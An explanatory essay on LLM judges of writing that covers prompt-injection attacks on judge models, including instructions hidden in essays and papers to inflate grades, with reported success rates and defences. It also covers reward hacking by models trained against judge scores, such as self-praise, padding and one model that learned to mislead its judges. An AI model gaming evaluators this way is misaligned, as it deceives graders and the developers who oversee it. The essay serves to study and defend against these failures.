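> The library is a salubrious axiom of Sundays. Consequently, its heating remains perspicacious, and therefore every door must promulgate.

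An editor would immediately reject an essay written by the BABEL generator. ETS researchers later reported that e-rater could recognise and flag such essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* argues that this solves a problem that doesn't exist, because the generator was a research tool that no student could have used in an exam. Its purpose was to show that students could add the same features to any essay themselves.

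The objection is fair if the flag detects only this generator's habits, but the flag is a real improvement if it detects incoherence in general. Testing it on nonsense from another source could show which is true, and testing it on good essays with unusual vocabulary could check for false alarms.

The ETS study had two advantages as a test. The experts knew how e-rater worked, so they could look for its worst failures instead of guessing. Two human readers also scored every essay, so a large gap between their scores and e-rater's was good evidence that e-rater had made a mistake, at least when the readers agreed with each other.

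### Kaggle's contest and its scoring

In "LLMs - You Can't Please Them All", a competition on the data-science website Kaggle, entrants submitted short essays to be scored by several LLM judges, and did well if the judges disagreed. According to Maloyan and Namiot's *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), the contest was meant to test whether entrants could get individual judges to give inflated scores far from the group's consensus. This is worth testing because designers often use a panel hoping that the other judges will make up for one judge's mistake.

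The scoring had four parts: disagreement between the judges on each essay, the spread of each judge's scores across essays, the quality of the English, and a penalty for repetition. The second part is the least obvious. Suppose three judges score from 0 to 9, and an entrant submits three essays with these results:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Variance across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
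| Essay 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Essay 3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| **Variance of the judge's own scores** | **0** | **0** | **0** | |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The mean score for each essay is 3, so the squared distances are 36, 9 and 9, and their average is 18, the highest possible variance for three scores between 0 and 9. But each judge gave every essay the same score, so the variance of each judge's scores across essays is 0.

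These results might show only that judge A is generous and the other two are harsh. Judges really do differ like this, as Sunkavalli's did on the Brazilian essays. An entrant could benefit from such a difference without finding anything interesting about the essays. Now suppose the high score moves from judge to judge:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Variance across judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
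| Essay 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Essay 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Essay 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| **Variance of the judge's own scores** | **18** | **18** | **18** | |

Both kinds of variance are now 18. Differences in strictness can't explain this, because every judge gives one high score and two low ones. Unless the scores were random, something about each essay must have affected which judge scored it high.

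How a contest combines the judges' separate variances also matters. Suppose the high score alternates between A and B over four essays, and C always gives 0. A and B each have a variance of 20.25 and C has a variance of 0, so the average is 13.5, which looks high even though C never changed its score. If the contest used the lowest variance instead of the average, this entry would get 0.

The language requirement discouraged entrants from submitting gibberish or computer code, and the penalty for repetition discouraged them from reusing nearly the same text. Neither measures whether an essay is good, because a text can be fluent and original without making an argument.

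### Why disagreement didn't reveal taste

The contest's title suggests a question about taste, and an entrant could in principle have treated it as one. If one judge gave high scores to sentimental metaphors and another to facts about heating bills, the entrant could learn what each judge rewarded and write a series of essays that each scored well with only one of them.

But honest differences of taste produce much less variance than the contest could reward. Suppose three judges give the letter about the heart 8, 4 and 3. They disagree a lot, yet the variance is only 4.7, about a quarter of the maximum of 18. To reach that maximum, at least one judge has to think the essay is perfect while another thinks it is worthless.

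LLM judges would rarely differ that much on ordinary essays. If n judges are equally strict, their scores have the same variance s² and any two judges' scores correlate at r, then the average variance across judges on an essay is

s² × (1 − r) × (n − 1) / n.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so s² is 2.25, and r is 0.5, close to the correlation between judges on task quality in Mukherjee and colleagues' study. For three judges, this gives 2.25 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.75. The maximum of 18 is 24 times as large. An entrant could write many essays and keep the most divisive ones, but these would still fall far short of the maximum.

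Maloyan and Namiot found that nearly all the effective entries relied on the judges treating text in the essay as instructions. This result is mostly about security, because a judge that follows instructions in an essay is no longer assessing it, and its score doesn't reflect any standard of good writing. The contest showed that some judges were easier to manipulate than others, or could be manipulated in different ways, but it didn't show that they had different standards for good writing.

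This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the contest's own measure as the target. When a contest rewards disagreement, entrants look for the easiest way to produce it, and overriding the judges turned out to be easier than studying what kinds of text they score highly.

Even random scores would do well, because judges with no preferences can still appear to disagree strongly. Suppose three broken judges give every essay either 0 or 9 with equal probability. All three give the same score a quarter of the time, and otherwise the variance between their scores is 18, so the average variance is 13.5. Each judge's own scores would also vary a great deal from essay to essay.

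Disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong. If three judges give an essay 9, 0 and 0, the variance is 18 whichever of them are wrong, if any. If a careful editor would give the essay an 8, the two judges that gave it a 0 are wrong. If the editor would give it a 1, the judge that gave it a 9 is wrong. If good editors would split in the same way, perhaps none of the judges is wrong.

Worse, the measure misses the most serious failure, an exploit that works on every judge. If all the judges give an empty essay a 9, the variance is 0 and the entrant gets no credit for disagreement. ETS's method would have caught this, because its human readers would have given the essay a low score. Shared mistakes are a particular concern for LLM panels, given that Kohli's nine judges amounted to only about two effective votes.

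Some disagreements that scored well would also have had little effect on a real panel. An essay with scores of 9, 0 and 0 has the same variance as one with scores of 9, 9 and 0, but a panel that takes the median, or middle score, gives the first essay a 0 and the second a 9. A panel that takes the mean would give the first essay a 3.

A contest about taste would need people to read at least the leading entries. The organisers could exclude any text that tries to direct the judge, then check whether human readers also disagreed about the rest. If the LLM judges disagreed about an essay on which nearly all readers agreed, at least one judge probably made a mistake. If the readers disagreed too, the entrant may have found a real difference in taste. Having three people read each of the top 50 essays would take only 150 readings.

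### Testing the attacks outside the contest

Maloyan and Namiot then ran their own experiments on five models, using 50 texts from each of four tasks. They tried several kinds of attack, including a plain instruction, an attack modelled on the contest's winning entry, and text that a program refined automatically using the judge's responses. They counted an attack as successful if it changed a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison. These are the success rates:

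| Judge | Plain instruction | Modelled on the winning entry | Automatically refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 55.5% | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.1% | 47.5% | 58.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.5% | 48.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 28.6% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 25.3% | 42.9% |

The attack modelled on the winning entry did worse than a plain instruction on every model, but the contest had rewarded entrants for making the judges disagree. Moving every judge's score in the same direction fails to do that, whereas the experiment counted each of those changes as a success.

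These rates are best treated as rough. The definition of success counts changes in either direction, so an attack would count as successful even if the judge noticed it and lowered the score by two points. Some scores and verdicts would also have changed on a second run without an attack. The margins of error look too small as well. The paper gives 4.2 percentage points for the 57.5% in the table, but a simple calculation for 200 trials gives about 7.

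The differences between the five models are large enough to hold despite these problems, though all five are now old. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted attacks much better than the three open-weight models, and attacks developed on the open-weight models succeeded on those two only about a quarter to a third of the time.

The attacks worked more often on data about people's preferences than on code reviews. Plain instructions succeeded 63.4% of the time on one set of human preferences and 38.9% on code. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that subjective judgements may be easier to manipulate, which would matter a lot for essays. It is plausible that a judge is easier to sway when there is no clear answer, but the tasks also differed in their texts and formats. If the two answers in a preference comparison are nearly equal, even a weak attack can reverse the verdict, just as swapping their order can.

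The experiments also covered both attackers who can only submit a text, like a student or someone writing to a newspaper, and attackers who can change the judge's own prompt. Plain instructions succeeded 42.3% of the time for the first group and 58.7% for the second. Only the first figure is relevant to the newspaper, assuming outsiders can't edit its judge's prompt.

### Whether panels and filters help

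A panel protects against an exploit only if the exploit usually fails on individual judges. If an exploit works on each of seven judges 30% of the time, independently, it will work on a majority of them about 13% of the time. But if it works on each judge 60% of the time, it will work on a majority about 71% of the time, so the panel is easier to beat than a single judge. If the judges tend to fail together, the panel makes less difference in both cases.

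Maloyan and Namiot report that mixed panels of models give much better protection than this suggests. Plain instructions succeeded 18.7% of the time against panels of five models and 12.4% against panels of seven. The automatically refined attack succeeded 26.8% and 19.3% of the time, respectively. They recommend using panels of five to seven different models for important decisions.

These results are hard to reconcile with the rates for single judges. If the five models in the table failed independently, a plain instruction would succeed against a majority of them about 49% of the time, not 18.7%. This may be because attacks raised some judges' scores and lowered others', so the changes cancelled out in the median. That would make the panels look good, but it would also mean that the rates for single judges overstate how often attackers got the result they wanted. The panels of seven are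 especially hard to interpret because the main experiments used only five models.

The same paper recommends comparing texts in pairs instead of scoring them, because attacks reversed verdicts less often than they succeeded overall. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, plain instructions succeeded 66.7% of the time but changed the verdict only 29.1% of the time. The overall success rate counts both changed scores and changed verdicts, so the two figures are not cleanly comparable. A better test would give the same texts to the same judge in both formats.

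Filters can also remove suspicious texts before a judge reads them. Maloyan and Namiot tested three filters. One looks for unusually predictable or unpredictable text, one looks for phrases typical of instructions, and one uses a separate model trained to recognise attacks. Each filter alone missed at least 32% of every kind of attack. Using all three together reduced the share missed to between 18.5% and 42.1%, depending on the kind of attack.

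The newspaper would also need to know how often these filters block honest writers, because a filter that blocks every letter would stop every attack. A letter complaining about people who cheat AI graders might well quote the sort of phrase that triggers a filter.

### What a contest can prove

A single successful entry disproves the claim that a judge can't be fooled, so nobody has to estimate an average or assume that the entry is typical. A contest is also much more likely than a small team to find rare failures. If each person has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a certain exploit, five testers would find it about 2.5% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵), while 500 entrants would find it about 92% of the time (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰).

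That calculation assumes the entrants search independently. In practice they read one another's ideas, so 500 entrants may explore far fewer than 500 approaches. But copying also means one entrant can improve an exploit that another only half discovered.

A contest in which nobody succeeds is some evidence that a judge is robust. If 500 independent entrants all fail, each one's chance of success was probably below 0.6%, because at any higher rate at least one would have succeeded with a probability of 95% or more. A more skilled attacker could still succeed, as could someone who can make more from an exploit than the contest's prize.

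Unlike fixed benchmarks, contests can also supply new tasks. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include the questions and answers of published tests, so a model may do well on a test because it has seen the answers before. A contest can keep its final tasks hidden until the deadline, so every model or entrant faces them under the same conditions. When the aim is to find exploits, entrants also try things the organisers would not have thought of.

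This advantage fades quickly once the winners publish their methods. Developers can train new models to resist those particular texts, as ETS modified e-rater to flag problem essays. Repeating the old attacks then shows whether developers fixed the known problem, but it is a weak test of whether the model would resist a new attack.

The main limitation is that contests select the best entries, so their results don't show how often a judge fails. Suppose one judge fails on 1 in 10 altered texts and another on 1 in 10,000. Entrants who can try 100,000 versions will find about 10,000 failures in the first judge and 10 in the second. The winning entry could look equally impressive in both cases, even though the second judge fails a thousand times less often on careless attempts. Estimating the failure rate would require a report of all the attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

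The harm an exploit does also depends on how many writers use it and on what the scores are for. Suppose 1,000 people write to the newspaper, 2% of them use an exploit, and it works 40% of the time. Only eight letters get inflated scores, so the average barely changes. But if the newspaper prints the ten letters with the highest scores, those eight could take most of the places.

### A later test with hidden instructions

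*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) measured average effects instead of looking for the most successful attack. The researchers hid instructions in papers telling models to award full marks, then asked models to grade the papers. Other researchers have already hidden such instructions in manuscripts to get favourable reviews.

They used 72 student papers in English, biology, psychology and political science, and 72 much longer research papers. Each model graded every paper on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 10. They set the scale so that ordinary papers would score near the middle, which left room for a hidden instruction to raise the score.

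Each of the 144 papers had seven versions. One had no hidden instruction, and the other six had either a single-sentence or a long-paragraph instruction hidden at the beginning, middle or end. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two configurations of GPT-5.2 each graded every version ten times, which makes 10,080 gradings each and about 40,000 in total.

The hidden instructions raised the marks these leading models gave by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark out of 10. They had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5, and their effects on GPT-5.2 were too small to matter in practice.

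Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the leading models. Long instructions at the beginning or middle of the research papers raised the marks it gave by more than 10 percentage points, while instructions at the end had no effect. A school that tested only instructions at the end would have wrongly concluded that Gemini was safe.

GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, did far worse. Its marks rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and instructions at the end of a paper had the largest effect. A school that chose a cheap model could therefore lose most of the protection that the leading models offer.

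The averages could hide large changes in individual papers' marks. An average rise of a quarter of a mark could mean that every paper gained a quarter of a mark, or that one paper in 20 gained about five marks and the rest gained nothing. The first would hardly matter to a school, but the second would let some students gain a lot by cheating. The school would need to know how many papers crossed a grade boundary.

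These results are compatible with those of the Kaggle contest. Kaggle's entrants could keep refining their essays, while Wanjura and colleagues used the same simple instructions throughout. The contest also rewarded the most extreme results, whereas the Wharton test averaged all of its results. The models, texts and aims differed as well. The improvement since the contest may be real, but the two results don't show how large it is.

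The Wharton test supports the fairly narrow conclusion that a student who pastes a simple instruction into an essay will probably gain little from most leading models. Wanjura and colleagues warn that more sophisticated attacks might work better. In the earlier experiments on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, automatic refinement raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points over a plain instruction. The Wharton results don't show how much refinement would help against the newer models.

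Models that resisted the instructions also rarely reported them. The leading models mentioned an attempted manipulation in 1.4% of gradings, and Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted best, mentioned one in 0.1%. GPT-4o mini never mentioned one. A teacher who reads the model's comments would almost never learn that a student had tried to cheat, and a school couldn't use those comments to estimate how often students try.

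Wanjura and colleagues suggest having another LLM review the grading when the stakes are high. A reviewer as easy to sway as GPT-4o mini might follow the same instruction if it also reads the paper. For hidden text, a simpler precaution is to give the judge only what a human reader would see on the page. A writer could still put an instruction in plain sight, but a person who read the paper could then spot it.

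## What happens when text is optimised for a judge

Using a judge's score to select, revise or train on text usually improves the text at first, because the score partly reflects quality. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while the text stops improving or gets worse, even if nobody means to cheat. The practical difficulty is noticing when this starts to happen. Even so, human readers have preferred the writing of several models trained on LLM judges' scores, sometimes by a wide margin.

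### Picking the best of a hundred texts

Suppose a judge's score is a text's true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score among 100 texts averages about 3.55. On average, half of that score is error, so the winning text's true quality averages about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the judge made no errors.

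Choosing from more texts still helps. Picking the best of 10,000 would raise the winner's score to 5.45 and its quality to 2.72.

That can change if some errors are very large. Suppose one text in 100, whatever its quality, has a feature that adds 10 to the judge's error:

| Texts to choose from | Winner's quality without the feature | Winner's score with it | Winner's quality with it |
|---|---|---|---|
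| 10 | 1.09 | 2.9 | 0.99 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 4.8 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 7.9 | 0.77 |

Among 100 texts, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the feature, and a text that has it will almost always win, even if its quality is only average. So picking from 100 texts gives a worse result than picking from 10, although the winning score is much higher.

The gap between score and quality widens further when a writer or training program finds a feature that the judge overrates and can add it to every text. Either will even accept a change that lowers quality by one point but raises the judge's error by two, because the score still rises by one. Optimisation can therefore make a text worse than it was at the start.

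### A model that revised college essays

The gap appeared without any training in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024). The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. An LLM judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 on grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score and suggested improvements. The same LLM, with a different prompt, then revised the essay. The cycle ran for five rounds, with either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in both roles.

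Twenty-three people with a background in the humanities scored the drafts using the same rubric, with three people scoring each draft. Nobody saw more than one draft from the same series of revisions, so they couldn't reward an essay for having improved.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge's scores then rose well above the readers', which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only qualities on which both sets of scores kept rising. On the other qualities, the readers' scores levelled off after one round or fell in later ones. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

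One of the essays was about leading a school speaking team. Two revisions raised the judge's score for detail from 5 to 9. The story was the same, but the heavy rain had become "torrential" and the essay now ended with two extra sentences about leadership. The model then returned the essay unchanged, and the judge lowered its score for detail to 7.

Pan and colleagues also had a separate copy of the judge score each draft without seeing the earlier ones. With GPT-3.5, its scores stayed close to the readers'. The researchers then varied whether the judge and the author saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap was clear when both saw the same number, and larger when both saw three. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, even if the judge saw more. These results don't all fit the explanation that a judge that sees earlier drafts gives credit for following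 its advice. The researchers suspect that a shared history leads the judge and the author, as copies of the same model, to misread the rubric in the same way. With only 23 essays in each condition, the study could also have missed a smaller gap. Either way, a designer can easily show the judge one draft at a time.

Those models are old, but later work hasn't settled whether newer ones avoid the problem. In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), GPT-4.1 acted as both writer and judge for 50 rounds on 100 creative writing tasks. Another automatic judge rated its final texts above those from other revision methods, but that doesn't show whether human readers would agree.

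### How training on a judge's scores works

Revision changes one text, while training changes everything the model writes afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same prompt and a judge scores them. A program then adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the better ones. A common method, GRPO, gives each answer an "advantage":

advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

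If four letters to the newspaper score 4, 6, 6 and 8, their average is 6 and their standard deviation is 1.41, so their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The program pushes the model towards the letter that scored 8 and away from the one that scored 4. A judge that marked every letter two points lower would produce the same advantages, so strictness does no harm here, although it matters a lot for a pass mark. A judge's preference for padding is still harmful because it changes which letters score above average.

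The score can come from a rubric. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions, using a rubric for each question. In a common version of this method, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

Other developers train a separate "reward model" to predict people's ratings. It isn't clear which approach is better for writing. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), an LLM judge generally gave better results than a reward model. But in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), reward models correlated slightly better with human ratings (0.43) than a group of LLM judges did (0.38).

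### Writing that people preferred

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that this training can work on subjective tasks. The researchers trained a judge to explain its preference before choosing, using more than 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had compared, plus pairs on which several LLMs agreed. On 500 new pairs, the judge matched the screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

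They then trained a story-writing model on the judge's verdicts and asked people to compare its stories with others on 300 new prompts. Compared with the same model before this training, people preferred the trained model's stories 72.4% of the time and the earlier model's 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

A judge that disagreed with experts on nearly a third of pairs could still produce such a large improvement because training combines many verdicts, so mistakes in different directions can largely cancel out. The same happened with the simulated judge that ranked models well despite being right only 60% of the time. The danger comes from mistakes that consistently favour the same feature. The judge also learned the taste of particular screenwriters, which other readers may not share.

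The gains in Jia, Yang and colleagues' *Writing-Zero* (2025) were smaller. On 166 writing tasks, mostly in Chinese, people rated the trained model's answer better than the earlier model's on 47, worse on 13 and about the same on 106. *RLMR* (2025) reports a human evaluation of 200 creative writing tasks. The model whose reward combined writing quality with checks on whether it had followed the instructions did better than the version trained on writing quality alone, even on content quality.

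The evidence for other successes is mainly automatic scores. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built more than 10,000 rubrics, one of which penalised clichés and preachy or artificial prose. Their model's average score on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. They also give examples of it sounding less like a typical chatbot. *Writer-R1* (2026) reports that a small model's score on WritingBench, a test of many kinds of writing, rose from 0.681 to 0.863. The model's texts were also substantially shorter than those it was compared with, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

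But automatic scores can be badly wrong about trained models. Jia and colleagues trained one model with a reward model that gave each text a single number, and some of its answers became unreadable. WritingBench still gave this model 8.87 out of 10, the highest score of the nine models and variants they compared. Their own evaluator, built to follow human ratings, ranked it next to last.

### When the score rises and the writing doesn't

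The same model learned to praise its own answers. On average, about 22% of its text explained how well the answer met the request. The figure was about 4% for a model trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs. That model's answers were also about 30% shorter.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied this process by planting biases in a judge. The paper describes a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, much as in the example of the best of 100 texts. An otherwise ordinary LLM judge gave a bonus for self-praise, blessing phrases, certain words or a particular format. In six of eight experiments, the model began to exploit the bonus, after 68 to 478 training steps. This tended to happen sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared often in good answers.

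The model scored 42.8 on a test of health questions before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. These results show how training can make an occasional habit routine, but not how common such biases are, because the bonuses were artificial.

Models can also over-optimise for ordinary judges with no planted bias. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model on a different set of questions. On the medical questions, both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 percentage points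 from its peak. The model's answers also converged on a template.

A better training judge reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) checked the criteria that a training judge credited a model with newly meeting. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge on medical questions, three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of these credits early in training and 65% later. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

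But even the better judge rewarded answers that were worse overall. When the three strong judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less concise, less relevant and less accurate.

The rubrics may explain why, since about 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and less than 9% for avoiding a fault. The newspaper's rubric, for example, might have ten equally weighted criteria, nine for things a letter should include and one for staying on topic. Adding a rambling paragraph that meets two more of the nine but fails the tenth would then raise a letter's score by 10 percentage points. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out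 that a model can similarly satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock disclaimer without reasoning about safety.

Both Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. measured quality with other LLMs, which may have their own preferences or share mistakes with the training judge. The declines they found are therefore less certain than the improvements that human readers reported for stories. The two studies also used more factual tasks than story writing.

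### A better judge on paper may not be better for training

A stronger judge can also be fooled. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, then used them to train other models. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, every model eventually got high scores from its training judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Using larger judges only delayed this.

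One model trained by judges that reasoned before scoring learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what the user asked. The researchers discovered this when they read its outputs. Until then, these judges had seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b also gave high scores to the models they trained. In a separate creative writing test, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's texts to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. A developer who looked only at the scores would have thought the training was a great success, although gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 may share weaknesses because OpenAI made both.

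Judges' agreement scores on existing texts were a poor guide to the models they produced in training. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a judge with a rubric but no reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b at 0.897 and a reasoning judge at 0.893, yet they led to very different models. Jia and colleagues found a similar mismatch. Their pairwise judge matched human preferences on 57.5% of creative writing pairs and their reward model on 64.7%, but the pairwise judge produced the better writing model according to their human-based evaluator. The two models were also trained with different methods, so the judge may not explain the whole difference. Still, existing texts may contain few of the tricks that a model will discover during training, so a judge can do well on those texts and fail later.

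### Which remedies worked

The simplest remedy is to stop training before quality declines. The training judge's score is little help in deciding when to stop, because it often keeps rising after quality starts to fall. A developer can instead have people or a stronger judge grade a sample from time to time. In Yang and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer but affordable for occasional checks.

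Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need another judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program calculates how likely the model is to write those answers with the rubric and without it. The two probabilities get closer as the model learns what the rubric rewards. In all four main experiments, they were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked.

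Another remedy is to vary the criteria during training. Yang and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each step, so a trick that satisfied one criterion wasn't rewarded every time. On scientific questions, dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, according to the stronger judge. On medical questions, it rose only from 28.2% to 30.1%. The answers also stayed more varied.

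However, all versions of that model had reached 67% to 70% on the scientific questions around step 200, so stopping there would have helped much more than dropping criteria did. The method slows the decline, which is useful when a developer can't tell exactly when to stop.

In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) changed the rubric more selectively. They replaced only the criteria on which every answer in a group got full marks, because those criteria no longer affected which answers the training favoured. They based the new criteria on differences between the current answers. On video scripts, a small model scored 63.7 out of 100 before training, 72.0 after training with fixed rubrics, and 75.8 when the new criteria penalised flaws that had appeared in its scripts. It scored 74.0 when the new criteria rewarded desirable qualities instead. GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and graded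 the final scripts, which could have inflated the gain, but people also preferred the flaw-based version in blind comparisons.

Penalising flaws also helped Huang and colleagues. Early in their project, the model learned to exploit individual criteria. They examined answers with suspiciously high scores, wrote a rubric describing the tricks and used it in later training. Their system could also let a failure on a critical criterion cancel the rest of the reward. They report that the new rubric prevented sudden jumps in the score and allowed longer training, but such a rubric can only cover tricks that somebody has noticed.

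Some remedies narrow what the judge has to decide. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check the criteria they can, and shows the judge only the material it needs for each remaining criterion. For example, a program can reliably count the words in a letter, but a judge still has to decide whether the letter is persuasive. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric before training begins, and developers can combine this with changes to the rubric during training.

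Comparing answers in pairs is a less certain remedy. Training with Jia and colleagues' pairwise judge greatly reduced padding and self-praise. But when people compared the best model trained this way with one trained on the reward model, they preferred the first on 28 tasks and the second on 18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Liu and colleagues found that models also over-optimised for a pairwise judge that did not use reasoning, and learned to mislead one that did.

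A correction based on human labels can also become outdated as the model is trained. Suppose the judge's pass rate for a model's letters rises from 80% to 95% while the editors' pass rate stays at 70%. Subtracting the old 10-point bias would give 85% and make it look as though the letters had improved.

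## LLM judges in schools, peer review and contests

LLM judges in schools, conferences and contests assess real texts, when something is at stake and writers can adapt to the judge. The results so far are mostly encouraging. In a large assessment of British pupils' writing, AI judges agreed with teachers about as often as teachers agree with one another. At a major conference, just over half of the people surveyed about AI reviews found them useful. But the organisations that report these results often run the systems themselves, and when a person and an LLM judge disagree, it is usually hard to tell which is wrong.

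### Seventy thousand pieces of school writing

No More Marking first tried having LLMs give each piece of writing a mark, but the models made baffling errors and often disagreed with people. It now has them compare two pieces at a time. Its *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* reports on an assessment of about 70,000 pieces by pupils in Years 7 to 9 (aged 11 to 14) at 177 UK secondary schools. Most of the schools followed its advice to leave 90% of the comparisons to the AI and 10% to teachers. The teachers made 133,983 decisions, and the AI judges agreed with 83% of them.

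The 83% figure measures how often teachers' decisions matched a single scale that combines all the human and AI comparisons, as No More Marking explained to a reader. The scale runs from about 300 to 700, and No More Marking calls a piece's position on it the "AI scaled score" because the AI made most of the comparisons. It counted an agreement if the teacher had chosen the piece with the higher score. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often the AI and a teacher reached the same verdict on the same pair.

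A scaled score, like an average of several people's ratings, is easier to agree with than a single verdict. Suppose every judge, human or AI, independently picks the higher-scoring piece in 83% of comparisons. If all pairs are equally hard, two judges agree on 0.83² + 0.17², or 72%, of pairs. If instead some pairs are obvious and judges can only guess at the rest, they agree on 83%. The AI's agreement with a teacher on single pairs could therefore be anywhere from 72% to 83%, if its verdicts are about as consistent as the teachers'. No More Marking says 83% is similar to the usual agreement between people, but that comparison is fair only if the figure for people also measures agreement with a pooled scale.

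The teachers' decisions also helped to set the scale, which makes agreement slightly more likely. The effect should be small where teachers made 10% of the comparisons, which gives each piece two human readings. But teachers made 133,983 comparisons across 70,000 pieces, or nearly four readings per piece on average, so some schools must have relied on teachers much more.

Teachers mostly disagreed with the scale about pieces of similar quality, which is reassuring. In half of the 22,913 disagreements, the two pieces were no more than 15 points apart, and in 90% they were no more than 45 points apart. Only 324 disagreements, or 0.24% of all the teachers' decisions, involved a gap of more than 80 points. Whether 15 points matters to a pupil depends on how close the pupil is to a grade boundary.

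The largest disagreement involved a piece in very untidy handwriting. The AI had transcribed it accurately, and No More Marking concluded that the teacher had overlooked a good piece of writing. It says that all the large disagreements among nearly 200,000 pieces judged this way were human errors. That is impressive, but No More Marking is assessing its own product. A stronger check would have outside teachers reread typed versions of the disputed pairs without knowing which verdict came from the AI. Even that wouldn't reveal mistakes that teachers and the AI share, such as giving too much credit for length. Transcription can also unfairly help a pupil if a model corrects the spelling, and No More Marking says it has had to work around models inventing text.

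A reader asked whether pupils could exploit the system with hidden instructions or favoured phrases. No More Marking replied that a person sees every piece twice and can report anything suspicious. Human review is a good defence against an obvious instruction, which most leading models in the Wharton test would have resisted anyway. It is much weaker against a style that the AI slightly overrates, because that style wouldn't look suspicious. The AI also makes nine comparisons for every one by a teacher. No More Marking had added AI judges to all its national assessments only that school year, so schools had had little time to learn what the AI rewards.

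### Automated scoring in a public exam

In Texas, a program sets most of the marks for written answers in the state's school exams, known as STAAR. It learns to score each question from answers that people have already scored, unlike an LLM judge that follows a prompt. It raises the same questions about appeals and errors as an LLM judge does, but the stakes are higher.

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes how the agency scores written answers using a computer program and human scorers. Before the agency uses the program on a question, the program must agree with human scorers as often as they agree with one another, and it must give a similar spread of scores. It then scores every English-language answer. At least a quarter of the answers also go to trained people, as do unusual answers and those the program scores with low confidence.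 The low-confidence answers are often on the border between two scores. Whenever a person scores an answer, the agency uses that score instead of the program's. People score all the Spanish-language answers.

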